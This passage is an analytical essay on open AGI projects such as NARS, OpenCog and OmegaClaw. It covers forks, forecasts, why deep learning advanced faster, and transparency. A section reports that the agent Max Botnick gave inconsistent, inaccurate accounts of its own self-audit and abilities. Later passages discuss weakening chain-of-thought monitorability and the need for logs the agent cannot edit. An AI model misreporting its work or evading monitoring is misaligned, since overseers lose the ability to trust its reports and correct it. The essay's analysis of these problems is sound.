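The word `seq` replaces `&/` and means that one event follows another. `predict` replaces the arrow, `call` marks an action, and `believe` replaces the full stop that marks a statement as a belief. The translator also reports the line where a mistake occurs, such as when a user leaves out one of the exactly two parts that `predict` needs. Brady ran 12 programs in both languages, and the reasoning engine gave the same output for both versions of each program.

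To measure readability, Brady compared 15 programs written in both DriftScript and Narsese. The DriftScript versions had 36% fewer symbol characters (107 instead of 167) and used 8 different symbols instead of 20. However, they were 1.68 times as long overall, because words take up more space than symbols.

The 36% figure depends on what counts as a symbol. Brady's list of DriftScript's eight symbols leaves out the quotation mark, although the language requires a pair around every concept name. In the rule above, DriftScript has 11 symbols without quotation marks and 15 with them, compared with Narsese's 13. If the 15 programs averaged two quoted names each, counting quotation marks would add 60 symbols and cancel the whole reduction. Quotation marks are much more familiar than `=/>`, which is a good reason to measure how well people understand the programs instead of counting characters.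 Brady acknowledges that the figures don't measure mental effort and that there was no user study.

DriftScript's clearer notation doesn't help with the harder part of learning NARS, which is working out why the system hasn't done what the user expected. A user can write correct rules and still see nothing happen, which an ordinary programmer would take for a bug. The result depends on how many steps the system runs, which concepts have priority and how high the threshold for acting is. Brady notes that even a plan with a few steps isn't guaranteed to work.

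DriftScript comes with DriftNARS, Brady's modified version of ONA. DriftNARS may prove the more useful of the two. It turns ONA into a component that programmers can put inside their own software. To carry out an action, it can send an ordinary web request to another program, such as one that controls a light, and that program can report the result. This makes it much easier to try NARS on a real task.

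### One design, many versions

DriftNARS joined a large family:

| Version | Language | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| OpenNARS | Java | The main research version |
| ONA | C | Faster, and meant for practical use |
| OpenNARS-4 | Python | A version in a much more widely known language |
| Narjure | Clojure | An attempt at OpenNARS 2.0 |
| ALANN | F# | A new control mechanism based on events |
| NARS-Python | Python | Covers part of the logic |
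| DriftNARS | C | Works as a component of other programs |

There are also versions in Prolog and MeTTa. Only DriftNARS started from a copy of another version's code, though developers often call all of these versions forks. The others are rewrites, mostly in different languages, so if someone fixes a bug in one, the developers of the others have to find and fix it themselves.

A good argument for having several versions of NARS is that control is its least settled part, and each version can try a different way of handling it. Hahm points out in *NARS-Python v0.3* that the theory leaves room for "subjective design decisions", so every version has its own control mechanism and behaves differently. Wang (2025) accepts in *A Logical Model of Intelligence* that others will implement only part of the design or adapt it to their own needs.

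Hammer and Lofthouse took ONA's logic from OpenNARS, its method of learning actions from an experimental version called ANSNA, and its control mechanism from ALANN. ONA was far faster than OpenNARS on the toothbrush puzzle. Later, logicmoo's *metta-nars* followed ONA's structure in Hyperon's programming language.

Each new version of NARS needs its own memory, inference rules, tests and instructions before it can do anything new. Hahm began NARS-Python in October 2020. Version 0.3 could read Narsese and apply basic rules, but Hahm wrote that it still lacked "any useful level of autonomy" and had no sense of timing, while ONA could already learn timed rules and act on them. The notes for Narjure still describe OpenNARS 2.0 as in development, and OpenNARS directs users to version 1.7.0 instead. The to-do list in SWI-Prolog's *Narsese on Prolog (NP)* starts with documenting the software and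 writing tests.

Separate versions seem to have helped mainly when their developers later worked together. Hammer had written ANSNA and Lofthouse had written ALANN, so they knew which parts were worth combining. With a shared set of tests, every developer could have learned which control mechanism worked best on which problems.

It is hard to tell how much effort the rewrites took away from OpenNARS, because volunteers choose their own projects, and someone who enjoys writing a reasoner in F# might never have helped with one in Java. But OpenNARS clearly needed more help than it got. In November 2025, it had 100 open issues, and nobody had added code to its main repository since March 2021.

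## Why deep learning advanced faster

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was less than a year old when the last new code went into OpenNARS's main repository in March 2021. GPT-3 had learned to translate, summarise and write simple programs by training on a huge body of text, without being given rules of inference, a set of needs or an attention economy. The founders' forecasts show how little they expected progress to come this way.

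### What the founders forecast

Goertzel predicted the most progress, and the soonest. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people start to transform the world. In 2009 he told a conference that seven years were left. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on the conference, noted his caveat that it would take ten years only "if we really tried".

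In another talk, Goertzel (2007) said that computer science could quite possibly produce a powerful AGI by 2020, given a concerted funding effort. He thought Novamente might do it in five years if it had enough money and everything went right. About 40% of the software existed then, and three people had just begun working on it full time.

He never got funding on the scale he wanted, so he can fairly say that nobody met his conditions. His engineering estimate is harder to defend, because the missing 60% included the hardest part, getting the components to work together, and no later version had all of them. But he was right to expect that computer science would get there well before anyone could copy the brain, which he put at around 2040, and that was far from obvious in 2007.

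Goertzel was less perceptive about where the advance would start. In *Ben Goertzel*, an interview with Nason from the Novamente years, he called AGI and narrow AI "qualitatively very different problems" and doubted that anyone could build a mind by combining solutions to many small problems. Language models did grow out of a narrow task, although it was a single task rather than a combination of many.

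In 2011 and 2012, Alexander Kruel wrote to AI experts to ask when AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Wang put the chance at 10% by 2020, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2050. His dates were earlier than the medians for the 20 experts who answered in full, which AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) gives as 2025, 2035 and 2070.

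However, Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean that a system processes information by roughly the same principles as people, regardless of what it can do. He gave Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a similar definition of AGI (Muehlhauser 2012). By Kruel's wording, Wang's forecast looks good, though perhaps a little too slow, at least for mathematics and programming. Nobody can score the forecast by Wang's definition without first agreeing on the mind's principles.

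Bach mostly listed what was missing instead of naming dates. Emerj's undated interview *Trending Now* partly covers why such dates are hard to project. *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI* (Grace, 2016) reports that in 2015 he thought researchers would first have to understand mental representations and the overall architecture of a mind. He estimated that they still needed between 12 and 200 more principles like backpropagation, the method for calculating how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error. In slides from the same year, Bach (2015) called for "whole, testable architectures".

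By 2022 he was much less sure, and this later view has held up better than any of the founders' other judgements about neural networks. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Is the universe a computer?* (2022), published about seven weeks before ChatGPT, he said GPT-3's power had surprised and frustrated him, and that he could not predict its limits if it had enough computing power. He still expected such models to reach their limits earlier than some other approaches, but said he had no proof.

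| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2006: a positive singularity in ten years, with real effort | Did not happen, and neither did the effort |
| Goertzel, 2007: AGI from Novamente in about five years, with enough money | Novamente never had all its parts |
| Goertzel, 2007: powerful AGI from computer science by 2020 | Too early, but right about the route |
| Wang, 2011 or 2012: a 50% chance by 2030 | Good on Kruel's wording, impossible to score on Wang's |
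| Bach, 2015: researchers must first understand the mind's architecture | Wrong for mathematics and programming |
| Bach, 2015: funding for AI will stay colossal | Right |
| Goertzel, 2026: human-level AGI perhaps in 12 to 18 months, perhaps in 36 to 48 | Still open |

In late 2009 Shane Legg, who worked outside the three projects and soon afterwards co-founded DeepMind, made a better forecast. He guessed in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that within ten years deep belief networks and similar methods would "essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI". Most of the methods he listed weren't the ones that succeeded, but he was right to expect progress from deep learning.

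The founders were not the only ones to misjudge how AI would develop. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), most machine learning researchers thought deep networks needed too much computing and lacked theoretical elegance until 2012, when a network called AlexNet recognised images far better than its rivals. A study from that year, *How We're Predicting AI*, found that experts' forecasts of AI contradicted one another and were no better than those of non-experts. The experts tended to put AI 15 to 25 years away, and Wang's median falls in the same range.

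### Neural networks in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments behave by acting in them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that at launch people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

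On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even a slight improvement on the standard approximation methods is infeasible in practice. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

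None of the three open systems appears to have a published score on any version of ARC-AGI. The closest equivalent is ONA's comparison with Q-learning, which had mixed results. OpenCog and MicroPsi have nothing as comparable.

ARC-AGI-3 would be a fair test for NARS, because it measures the kind of adaptation that Wang calls intelligence. Someone would have to write a program that translates the screen into Narsese, and a bad result might come from that program rather than from NARS. But the language models also started below 1%, so a low score would be useful if it kept rising.

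### More computing and the bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known explanation for results like these. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that can use more computing win in the long run, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers prefer to build their own understanding of a problem into their methods. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a simpler method with more computing overtakes theirs.

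In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that two methods, search and learning, seem to keep improving with more computing.

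OpenCog only partly resembles the approaches that fell behind. Goertzel and colleagues record that Goertzel thought it absurd to encode a mind's knowledge by hand. MOSES is a search method, and PLN searches for chains of inference. But more computing would have improved them little. Each extra yes-or-no choice in a program doubles the number of possible programs, so a search that tried them all would need about 1,000 times the computing to handle ten more choices. MOSES does not try every program, but nobody has shown that it avoids this problem. Neural networks, by contrast, have kept improving fairly predictably over many tenfold increases in computing.

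OpenCog and MicroPsi did build in a theory of the mind's parts, such as the kinds of memory it has or the needs that drive it. Sutton would leave that out too, because he thinks the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to design.

He chose his cases with hindsight, though, and most come from tasks with a clear winner or a right answer. As he acknowledges, even the vision networks he praises include some human design, such as convolution, which means looking for the same feature everywhere in an image. Better design can also matter a great deal, as it did when ONA outdid OpenNARS on the toothbrush puzzle.

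Two findings would seriously weaken Sutton's argument. The first would be that a designed system gains on neural networks as both get more computing power, but nobody has tested this with a large NARS or a complete OpenCog. The second would be that neural networks have reached a plateau. Goertzel wrote in spring 2026 that this had begun, because a tenfold increase in training computing power now brought only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks. He cites no source for the figure, and it wouldn't describe a plateau anyway, since at that rate three tenfold increases would bring about an eightfold improvement.

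Later data from OpenAI show no sign that deep learning is reaching its limits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen text. Its report, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), found that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, so better methods probably contributed as well as more computing power, which supports Goertzel's view that size alone isn't enough.

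### The hardware lottery

An idea can also succeed because it happens to suit the available machines, which Sara Hooker, then at Google, called the hardware lottery. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1963 and deep convolutional networks to 1982, but reports that most researchers took three more decades to see their promise. An ordinary processor moves data through one narrow channel, which makes it slow at multiplying large tables of numbers, and this multiplication is most of what neural networks do. Graphics chips, designed for video games, do many of these multiplications at once. In 2012 researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

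This explanation fits OpenCog fairly well, since its graph searches gained little from graphics chips. Goertzel still complains about having to use infrastructure designed for matrix multiplication. Small projects can't easily develop their own chips. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new one at $30 million to $80 million, and SingularityNET's entire token sale might barely have covered that.

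But symbolic AI had once had the same kind of advantage. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to know Lisp or Prolog, programming languages well suited to logic. Several of the specialised AI computers of the 1980s were also designed for these languages, including those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, on which the government spent roughly $400 million over a decade. Even with this hardware, these languages and most of the field's attention, symbolic researchers did not produce a general reasoner.

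A defender could reply that those computers were tiny by today's standards, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Current hardware doesn't favour every neural network either. Capsule networks, an unusual design for vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips. Hyperon's new engine, MORK, may eventually provide a test. If it makes searches thousands of times faster and Hyperon still gets no better at any task, hardware wasn't the main obstacle.

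### Shared benchmarks

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) defines a benchmark as a prediction task, a shared dataset with part set aside for testing, a measure of success and a public ranking. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had the money and authority to make benchmarking the normal way to judge AI research, and the paper credits it with helping to move the field from symbolic methods to machine learning.

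Benchmarks can also change sceptics' minds. Deep networks had a bad reputation before AlexNet's result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep networks, or might never have accepted them.

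AGI researchers did try to agree on something similar. Bach and Goertzel both worked on the roadmap presented in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which had a practical goal for measuring progress. Goertzel (2014) still found measures of partial progress "controversial and problematic", although he thought human-level AGI itself would be fairly easy to recognise, for example if it graduated from school.

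In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) blamed the difficulty on "tricky cognitive synergy", the idea that a system with most of its parts may perform little better than one with only a few.

Having benchmarks doesn't explain why neural networks in particular won, because older machine learning methods such as support vector machines, boosting and Bayesian networks had benchmarks too, yet faded from about 2014. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), the researchers Koch and Peterson partly attribute this to benchmarks rewarding accuracy, which favours methods that reliably gain from scale. *Position* (2026) adds that a ranking often depends on the choice of test set, and that random variation between runs can be larger than a reported gain. These problems are a good reason to ignore a one-point lead, but they can't account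 for a rise from under 1% to 70%.

Benchmarks probably sped up the shift to deep learning, which had other causes. Even that effect would be doubtful if a symbolic system had made no progress despite years of steady feedback from a good benchmark. OpenCog, OpenNARS and MicroPsi never had such feedback, so their record can't settle whether benchmarks had this effect.

### One objective or many modules

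A language model's basic training has a single objective, predicting the next word. Backpropagation turns each error into a small correction for every connection in the network, of which there may be billions. All parts of the network therefore improve by the same measure and adapt to one another.

OpenCog's developers had to tune their system's settings by hand. A system with six components, each with five settings that can take three values, has about 200 trillion possible combinations. When it does badly, the developers can't tell which setting to change. Webmind's team had already run into this problem in 2001.

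Kristinn Thórisson (2009), who later helped compare ONA with other learning programs, argued that a mind has many different parts with dense connections between them, so any way of dividing it up for study ignores connections that matter. Thorisson and Nivel (2009) noted that programmers already struggled to make large desktop applications run and scale well, and those are far simpler than a mind.

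The difficulty of tuning is probably the best explanation of OpenCog's problems, but it doesn't explain NARS well. Pei Wang's simpler design has relatively little to tune, and it didn't take off either.

The explanation would also be weaker if systems made of separately built parts overtook those trained as a whole. This is happening to some extent, because today's agents add tools, stored notes and search to a language model. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 solved a number puzzle 4% of the time when it followed one line of reasoning and 74% when it could explore several and backtrack. But the added search was simple, and most of the system's ability still came from a model trained as a single network.

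### The cost of explicit knowledge

Symbolic systems also need statements to reason about, and for a long time people had to write them. Cyc's staff have been writing them since 1984 and have produced tens of millions. A language model learns much of the same knowledge, less reliably, from text that people wrote for other purposes.

Cyc is also the best evidence against this explanation. Its team did the work of assembling millions of statements, but the system still wasn't generally intelligent. It must have lacked something else, and one likely candidate is a good way to choose which statements to use.

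Developers can now test with little effort whether lack of knowledge was the main obstacle, because a language model can turn ordinary text into formal statements, as OmegaClaw's does. If it was, Hyperon and ONA should improve quickly over the next few years. If they still manage only toy problems with millions of statements, the main obstacle was something else, most likely control.

None of these explanations covers all three projects. The most convincing account combines Sutton's argument with the single training objective. More computing and more text could improve every part of a deep learning system at once. OpenCog and NARS had no comparable way to use either, even if they could have afforded the computing. Graphics chips made deep learning affordable, and benchmark results led people to switch to it.

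### The founders' objections to language models

In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues wrote that human-level AGI would "defy achievement via simplistic cognitive architectures" such as language models or systems centred on them. In 2026 Goertzel listed missing features, including structured memory that lasts across sessions, reasoning that can inspect its own intermediate steps, and a model of the self.

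In 2022, Bach complained of GPT-3's "amnesia" because it forgot everything after each request. According to Verschure's podcast summary, *Joscha Bach on artificial general intelligence and deep learning*, Bach also thinks deep learning has not solved grounding (connecting symbols to the world), abduction (finding the best explanation for something) or epistemic autonomy (roughly, the ability to decide for oneself what to believe). Researchers with no stake in these projects make similar criticisms. Qureshi and colleagues say language models lack persistent memory, causal reasoning and grounded understanding, and that scaling won't supply them.

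The objection about memory accurately describes how released models work. Their weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, and an agent remembers things by saving notes and reading them back. Goertzel dismisses this as "hacking scaffolding", although OmegaClaw's own long-term memory works much the same way.

It has mattered less than he and Bach expected. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, spent 24 days turning a human proof of about 15,000 pages into a form that a computer could check. They could hardly have done this without keeping track of their work throughout. Notes may still be a poor substitute for practice, because an agent that has only written down how to do something may have to work it out again each time.

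ARC-AGI-3 tests short-term learning, because the agent has to discover how each environment works while acting in it. GPT-6.2 Astra can evidently do that. The test doesn't show whether the model would still have the skill a month later, which continual learning requires. Goertzel could also point out that a different setup around the same model changed the score by 30 percentage points, so the result doesn't depend on the model alone.

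Bach doubts the grounding objection. He remembers people in his department arguing, when he was an undergraduate, about whether anyone could get meaning from text alone. By 2022 he thought that no symbol points directly at the world, even in a human mind, and that a mind can only find regularities in the patterns it receives. He suspected that a model could eventually work out physics from text, though it would take much longer than a child does.

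He also imagined putting GPT-3 in a robot. One program would describe in words what the robot senses, GPT-3 would continue the story, and another program would turn the story into movements. He asked how anyone could distinguish this from an intelligent system, apart from problems such as the amnesia.

Mathematical proofs are a weak test here, because mathematics doesn't require a body. Goertzel suggests a better one: asking a system to follow a complex molecular interaction over several sessions and predict how the interaction will change in new conditions. He believes scaling isn't improving this ability, but he gives no results.

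His spring 2026 claim that long-horizon reasoning was improving only slowly has held up worst. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture appeared that October.

### Proof checkers and hybrid designs

The best evidence for combining neural networks with symbolic software also comes from mathematics. OpenAI released its proof with a version in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks proofs. A neural model writes each step in Lean, and the checker accepts the step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results. If a step fails, the checker reports where, and the model can try again. Mathematicians then don't have to trust the model, but they still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

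In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. Without a checker, someone would have had to check the whole proof by hand.

This supports a claim that OpenCog's developers had made for years, that explicit rules let people check a conclusion in a way that a neural network doesn't. It supports their designs much less, because CogPrime's reasoning system was supposed to help decide what to do next, while a proof checker leaves that to the neural model and only checks whether a step is valid.

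Lean also uses the kind of logic Wang designed NARS to replace, one with fixed axioms and no way to represent partial evidence. That logic suits mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, but a doctor weighing conflicting symptoms needs something more like NAL or PLN.

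## What open code did for transparency and safety

Lean lets people check a proof without knowing how a neural model found it. With a whole AI system, though, people usually want to know whether outsiders can read its source code, whether anyone can find out why it reached a particular conclusion, and who decides how it develops. A project can be open in some of these ways but not others.

| System | Source code | Reasons for a conclusion | Who decides |
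|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCog | Open | Good for PLN and MOSES | A few lead developers |
| OpenNARS and ONA | Open | Good | Wang, Hammer and a few colleagues |
| MicroPsi 2 | Open | Fair | Bach and colleagues |
| OmegaClaw | Open, though the language model may be closed | Good for the logic, poor for the choice of premises | SingularityNET's researchers |

Outsiders have used the open code. Brady, who did not belong to Wang's group, turned ONA into DriftNARS. Sanyal built a ReCoN from Bach and Herger's description, then published the code and a notebook that runs in a web browser.

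MicroPsi's reasons for what it does are harder to trace because its node nets mix readable and unreadable parts. A person can follow a script such as "trunk, then leaves" one unit at a time, but a learned visual feature is only a set of connection strengths. Sanyal left neural learning out of the new ReCoN partly to keep the program easy to inspect.

### Following an answer back to its inputs

Of the three systems, NARS shows the reasons for its conclusions most clearly. In one of Brady's examples, DriftNARS concludes from two inputs that a robin is an animal. It prints the answer with a "stamp" listing the inputs it used, here numbers 2 and 1.

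A user can look up those two inputs and check the calculation. If input 2 later turns out to be false, the user can search for every other belief with a 2 in its stamp.

Similarly, when DriftNARS decides to act, it can report the rule it used, the condition that triggered the rule and the expectation that the action would work. Another program could store these reports, so an investigator could later find out why the system pressed a switch.

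The stamp lists the inputs behind an answer, but not the steps from those inputs to the answer or why the control mechanism combined certain beliefs and not others. NARS also deletes beliefs to make room, so an input may no longer be in memory when someone wants to check it. An auditor would need a separate record of everything the system received.

### What happens with millions of beliefs

The evidence behind a well-supported NARS belief is harder to read through than a record of two inputs. When the constant k in the confidence formula is 1, a belief with confidence c rests on c / (1 − c) pieces of evidence, which is 99 for a confidence of 0.99 and 999 for 0.999. If each piece came from a separate observation, a complete record for the latter would have 999 entries, so the beliefs that most deserve trust would also have the longest records.

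Nobody could read the whole store either. At five seconds per belief, reading a million beliefs would take about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work, and the system would have changed many of them by then.

People could still search the record of inferences. An auditor could start from one suspicious conclusion and read only the steps that led to it, or find everything derived from a discredited source. A neural network spreads what it has learned over many connections and has no such record, so NARS and OpenCog should keep this advantage at a large scale.

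Unnamed concepts may be a bigger problem than the numbers. People chose the names "robin" and "bird", but a system that learns for itself will form concepts that nobody has named. Goertzel expected most Atoms in OpenCog to match no English word. A chain of reasoning could then link one unnamed pattern to another, and a person could check all the arithmetic without understanding what the conclusion was about.

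No one has tested this, because none of these systems has learned millions of beliefs. Researchers could test it fairly simply by planting one false input in stores of 1,000, 100,000 and a million beliefs and timing how long people take to trace a wrong answer back to it. Tracing might be slow even in small stores, since Brady reports that Narsese is hard to read and that this slows debugging.

### When a language model picks the premises

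OmegaClaw's language model selects the premises for NAL and PLN. Even if the premises are all true, the conclusion can mislead when the model has left out relevant information.

Suppose a user asks OmegaClaw whether a supplier delivers on time. The company's emails mention ten deliveries, six on time and four late. The language model overlooks three of the late ones and passes only seven deliveries to NAL:

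| Evidence given to NAL | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten deliveries, six on time | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Seven deliveries, six on time | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

NAL's calculation is correct in both cases, and every premise is true. The trail for the second answer would list seven real deliveries but not show that three were missing, so the user would have to go back to the emails.

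OmegaClaw's logs help a little. According to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, users can watch which skills the agent uses and read its reasoning. But the language model would also generate the explanation for choosing those seven deliveries, and that explanation might omit the others because the model had not detected them.

One remedy would be to take the choice away from the model. A fixed program could pull every delivery record from a database and count them, and the model would only phrase the answer. This works for questions someone has anticipated, but much of the appeal of a language model is that it can handle questions no one anticipated.

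### An agent's audit of its own beliefs

Goertzel describes a case from 2026 in which Hammer asked OmegaClaw's first agent, Max Botnick, to audit its beliefs about itself. Max recorded seven beliefs, which a colleague named Kevin then challenged.

Max later gave two accounts of the result. In the first, five of the seven beliefs were inflated, and only the outside challenge exposed them. In the second, Max's own audit caught none and Kevin caught two. Goertzel quotes both without commenting on the difference.

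Both accounts could be true if Kevin exposed two inflated beliefs and three more were found later. But Max had said that Kevin's challenge exposed the inflated beliefs, without mentioning a later discovery. The language model may have got a number wrong. Goertzel's post doesn't include the seven beliefs, Kevin's challenges or the stored records, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

The number matters because Max used it in a formula. Goertzel had sent it a paper, written largely by language models, on when honesty pays for an intelligent agent. Max objected that an agent can't correct a false belief about itself if it can't detect it. Goertzel agreed and added a limit on the agent's overall dishonesty, H:

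H ≤ (ε + K + 2λζ) / (λθ − B)

The top line allows for error, the cost of audits (K) and noise in the audits (ζ). On the bottom line, λ is the penalty for dishonesty, B reflects the cost of honest repair, and θ is the share of hidden defects that audits expose. As Max pointed out, if θ is 0, the limit doesn't hold however large the penalty is.

Max estimated θ as 2/7, or about 0.286. But θ is a share of the defects, not of all the beliefs examined. If five beliefs were inflated and Kevin caught two, θ should be 2/5. If Kevin caught all five, it should be 1. With some made-up values (λ = 10, B = 1, ζ = 0.05, and ε and K adding up to 0.5), these readings give very different limits:

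| Reading of the audit | θ | Limit on H |
|---|---|---|
| Max's estimate, 2/7 | 0.286 | 0.81 |
| Kevin caught two of five | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Kevin caught all five | 1 | 0.17 |

Goertzel was impressed that Max connected the mathematics to its own history. Max made a good objection, but it also either put the wrong number into the formula or misreported what had happened.

Max made other unreliable statements about itself. It said it couldn't open Google Drive links, then opened one after Goertzel questioned this. A few days after the discussion of honesty, it said it had written code for the new audits but wasn't yet running it in its main loop. The headline of Goertzel's post nonetheless includes the claim that the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly".

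A full log could settle several of these questions by showing how many beliefs Max changed, when, and after whose message, and whether the main loop ever called the new code. The log would have to be stored where the agent couldn't edit it, because OmegaClaw can run commands and change its own skills.

Even a complete log would not prove that the beliefs were inflated, since it would record only that Kevin thought so and Max agreed. If Max believed that it remembered what users told it, someone would have to test its memory. The log also would not prove that correcting a belief changed what the agent did, because the language model might answer without consulting the belief. Researchers could check by restoring the old belief and asking the same questions again.

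According to both of Max's accounts, its self-audit found nothing, but an outsider found a problem. One case proves little, but it supports the remedy Max and Goertzel settled on, scheduling audits whether or not the agent has noticed a problem.

### Open weights and visible reasoning

Outsiders can switch off parts of an open-weight model to see what changes, which they can't do with a closed one. But the weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and no record links an answer to the training text behind it. OmegaClaw could run on an open-weight model, which would make every part of it public, but a user still wouldn't know why the model had picked those seven deliveries.

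Much of the hope for overseeing the most capable models has rested on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a unique opportunity because people or other programs can read the reasoning and look for an intention to misbehave. They also warn that the opportunity may be fragile and that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

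Evidence from late 2026 supports the warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their working. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its working contains. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written working as they grow more intelligent.

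The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reached a similar conclusion from its tests of models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

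NARS can reach a conclusion only by applying its rules to stored beliefs, so its reasoning trail is part of the calculation, whereas a chain of thought may leave out what actually produced the answer. However, NARS has shown this on small puzzles, and a system can be easy to monitor partly because it does so little. The models people want to monitor can write large programs and prove hard theorems.

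OmegaClaw combines the two and has the weaknesses of both. As language models get better at reasoning without writing out the steps, OmegaClaw's choice of premises will become harder to inspect, even though the logic that follows stays clear. Goertzel's plan to move control from the language model to the Atomspace would help, if it works.

### The dispute over open development

Goertzel and Pitt thought openness would probably make AGI safer, but they knew that malicious people could copy the code. They argued in 2012 that plenty of dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorists rarely use it, because the people who join terrorist groups usually can't turn published research into working technology.

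This is reasonable for most technologies, but AGI may be an exception, because a system with general intelligence could supply the engineering skill that such a group lacks. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that they had no way to estimate how much protection the lack of skill provides, and that neither open nor closed development was a "panacea".

Copying also can't be undone. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model can withdraw access or add a filter, but nobody can recall code that thousands of people have downloaded. Anyone who has the code can remove its safeguards. A licence can require people to share their changes, but someone planning to do harm could ignore it.

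In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom raised a different concern, which applies even if nobody has bad intentions. Suppose one laboratory is a year ahead of its rivals and a safety method would delay it by six months. It can use the method and still finish first. If publishing all its code shrinks its lead to one month, using the method means losing the race. Openness could therefore make competitors less willing to accept safety measures that slow them down or limit performance.

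Bostrom thought the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, and that openness might make it less likely that a small group would keep the benefits of AI for itself. He didn't conclude that AI research should be secret. Sharing safety methods and goals seemed good to him in nearly every respect, but he thought sharing source code, scientific results and capabilities could make the race to develop AI worse. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Viktoriya Krakovna also asked which parts of the work should be open, and noted that AI safety researchers disagreed.

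Goertzel has since replied to the worry about races in DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, an interview from around the release of Hyperon Alpha 1. He argues that if AGI develops on an open network, it becomes a shared resource like Linux, and political leaders would find it harder to present it as a race between countries. This might be true if the open network were in the lead, but if it is behind, the leading laboratories can use its ideas without sharing their own.

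He also says that MeTTa's design will let people verify what a program does before it runs. That would be valuable for a program written entirely in MeTTa, such as a contract that moves money. But it wouldn't cover a neural network that the program calls, and in OmegaClaw a neural network makes most of the decisions.

In *Suspicious Minds*, Christoph Winter (2026) argues that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. By that standard, a closed model that independent inspectors examine thoroughly could be safer than an open one whose code nobody reads.

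The three projects provide some evidence about Goertzel and Pitt's claim that outsiders find mistakes. Outside researchers tested ONA and published results that showed both strengths and weaknesses. OpenCog got much less scrutiny, and changes to the Atomspace were usually merged within hours with almost no comment. Anyone could review the public code, but few people had the time or interest.

Openness did expose at least one practical risk that users of a closed product might never have found out about. OmegaClaw's public setup guide tells users that they can talk to their agent in a chat channel with a unique name. It warns that anyone else who joins the channel while it is unattended gets full access to the agent, along with whatever permissions it has on the user's machine. The channel's name therefore functions as a password.

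The projects provide almost no evidence about whether open code leads to misuse or speeds up a race to build AI. None of the three systems is known to have helped anyone do serious harm, but they weren't capable enough to be much use for it. They were also too far behind the leading laboratories to affect how fast those laboratories moved.

### What token holders have voted on

SingularityNET's token holders have voted several times, but the known votes were about the token and its blockchain. In an early vote, over 90% supported moving from the Ethereum blockchain to Cardano and issuing new tokens, according to AMBCrypto's *SingularityNET initiates Phase 2 of migration to Cardano*.

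The 2024 merger with Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol also went to a vote. ASI Alliance's *How do I vote on the proposal?* told AGIX holders that each token would count as one vote, so a person with a million tokens could outvote 999 people with a thousand each. CoinGape's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Holders Endorses ASI Alliance* reports that a large majority approved the merger.

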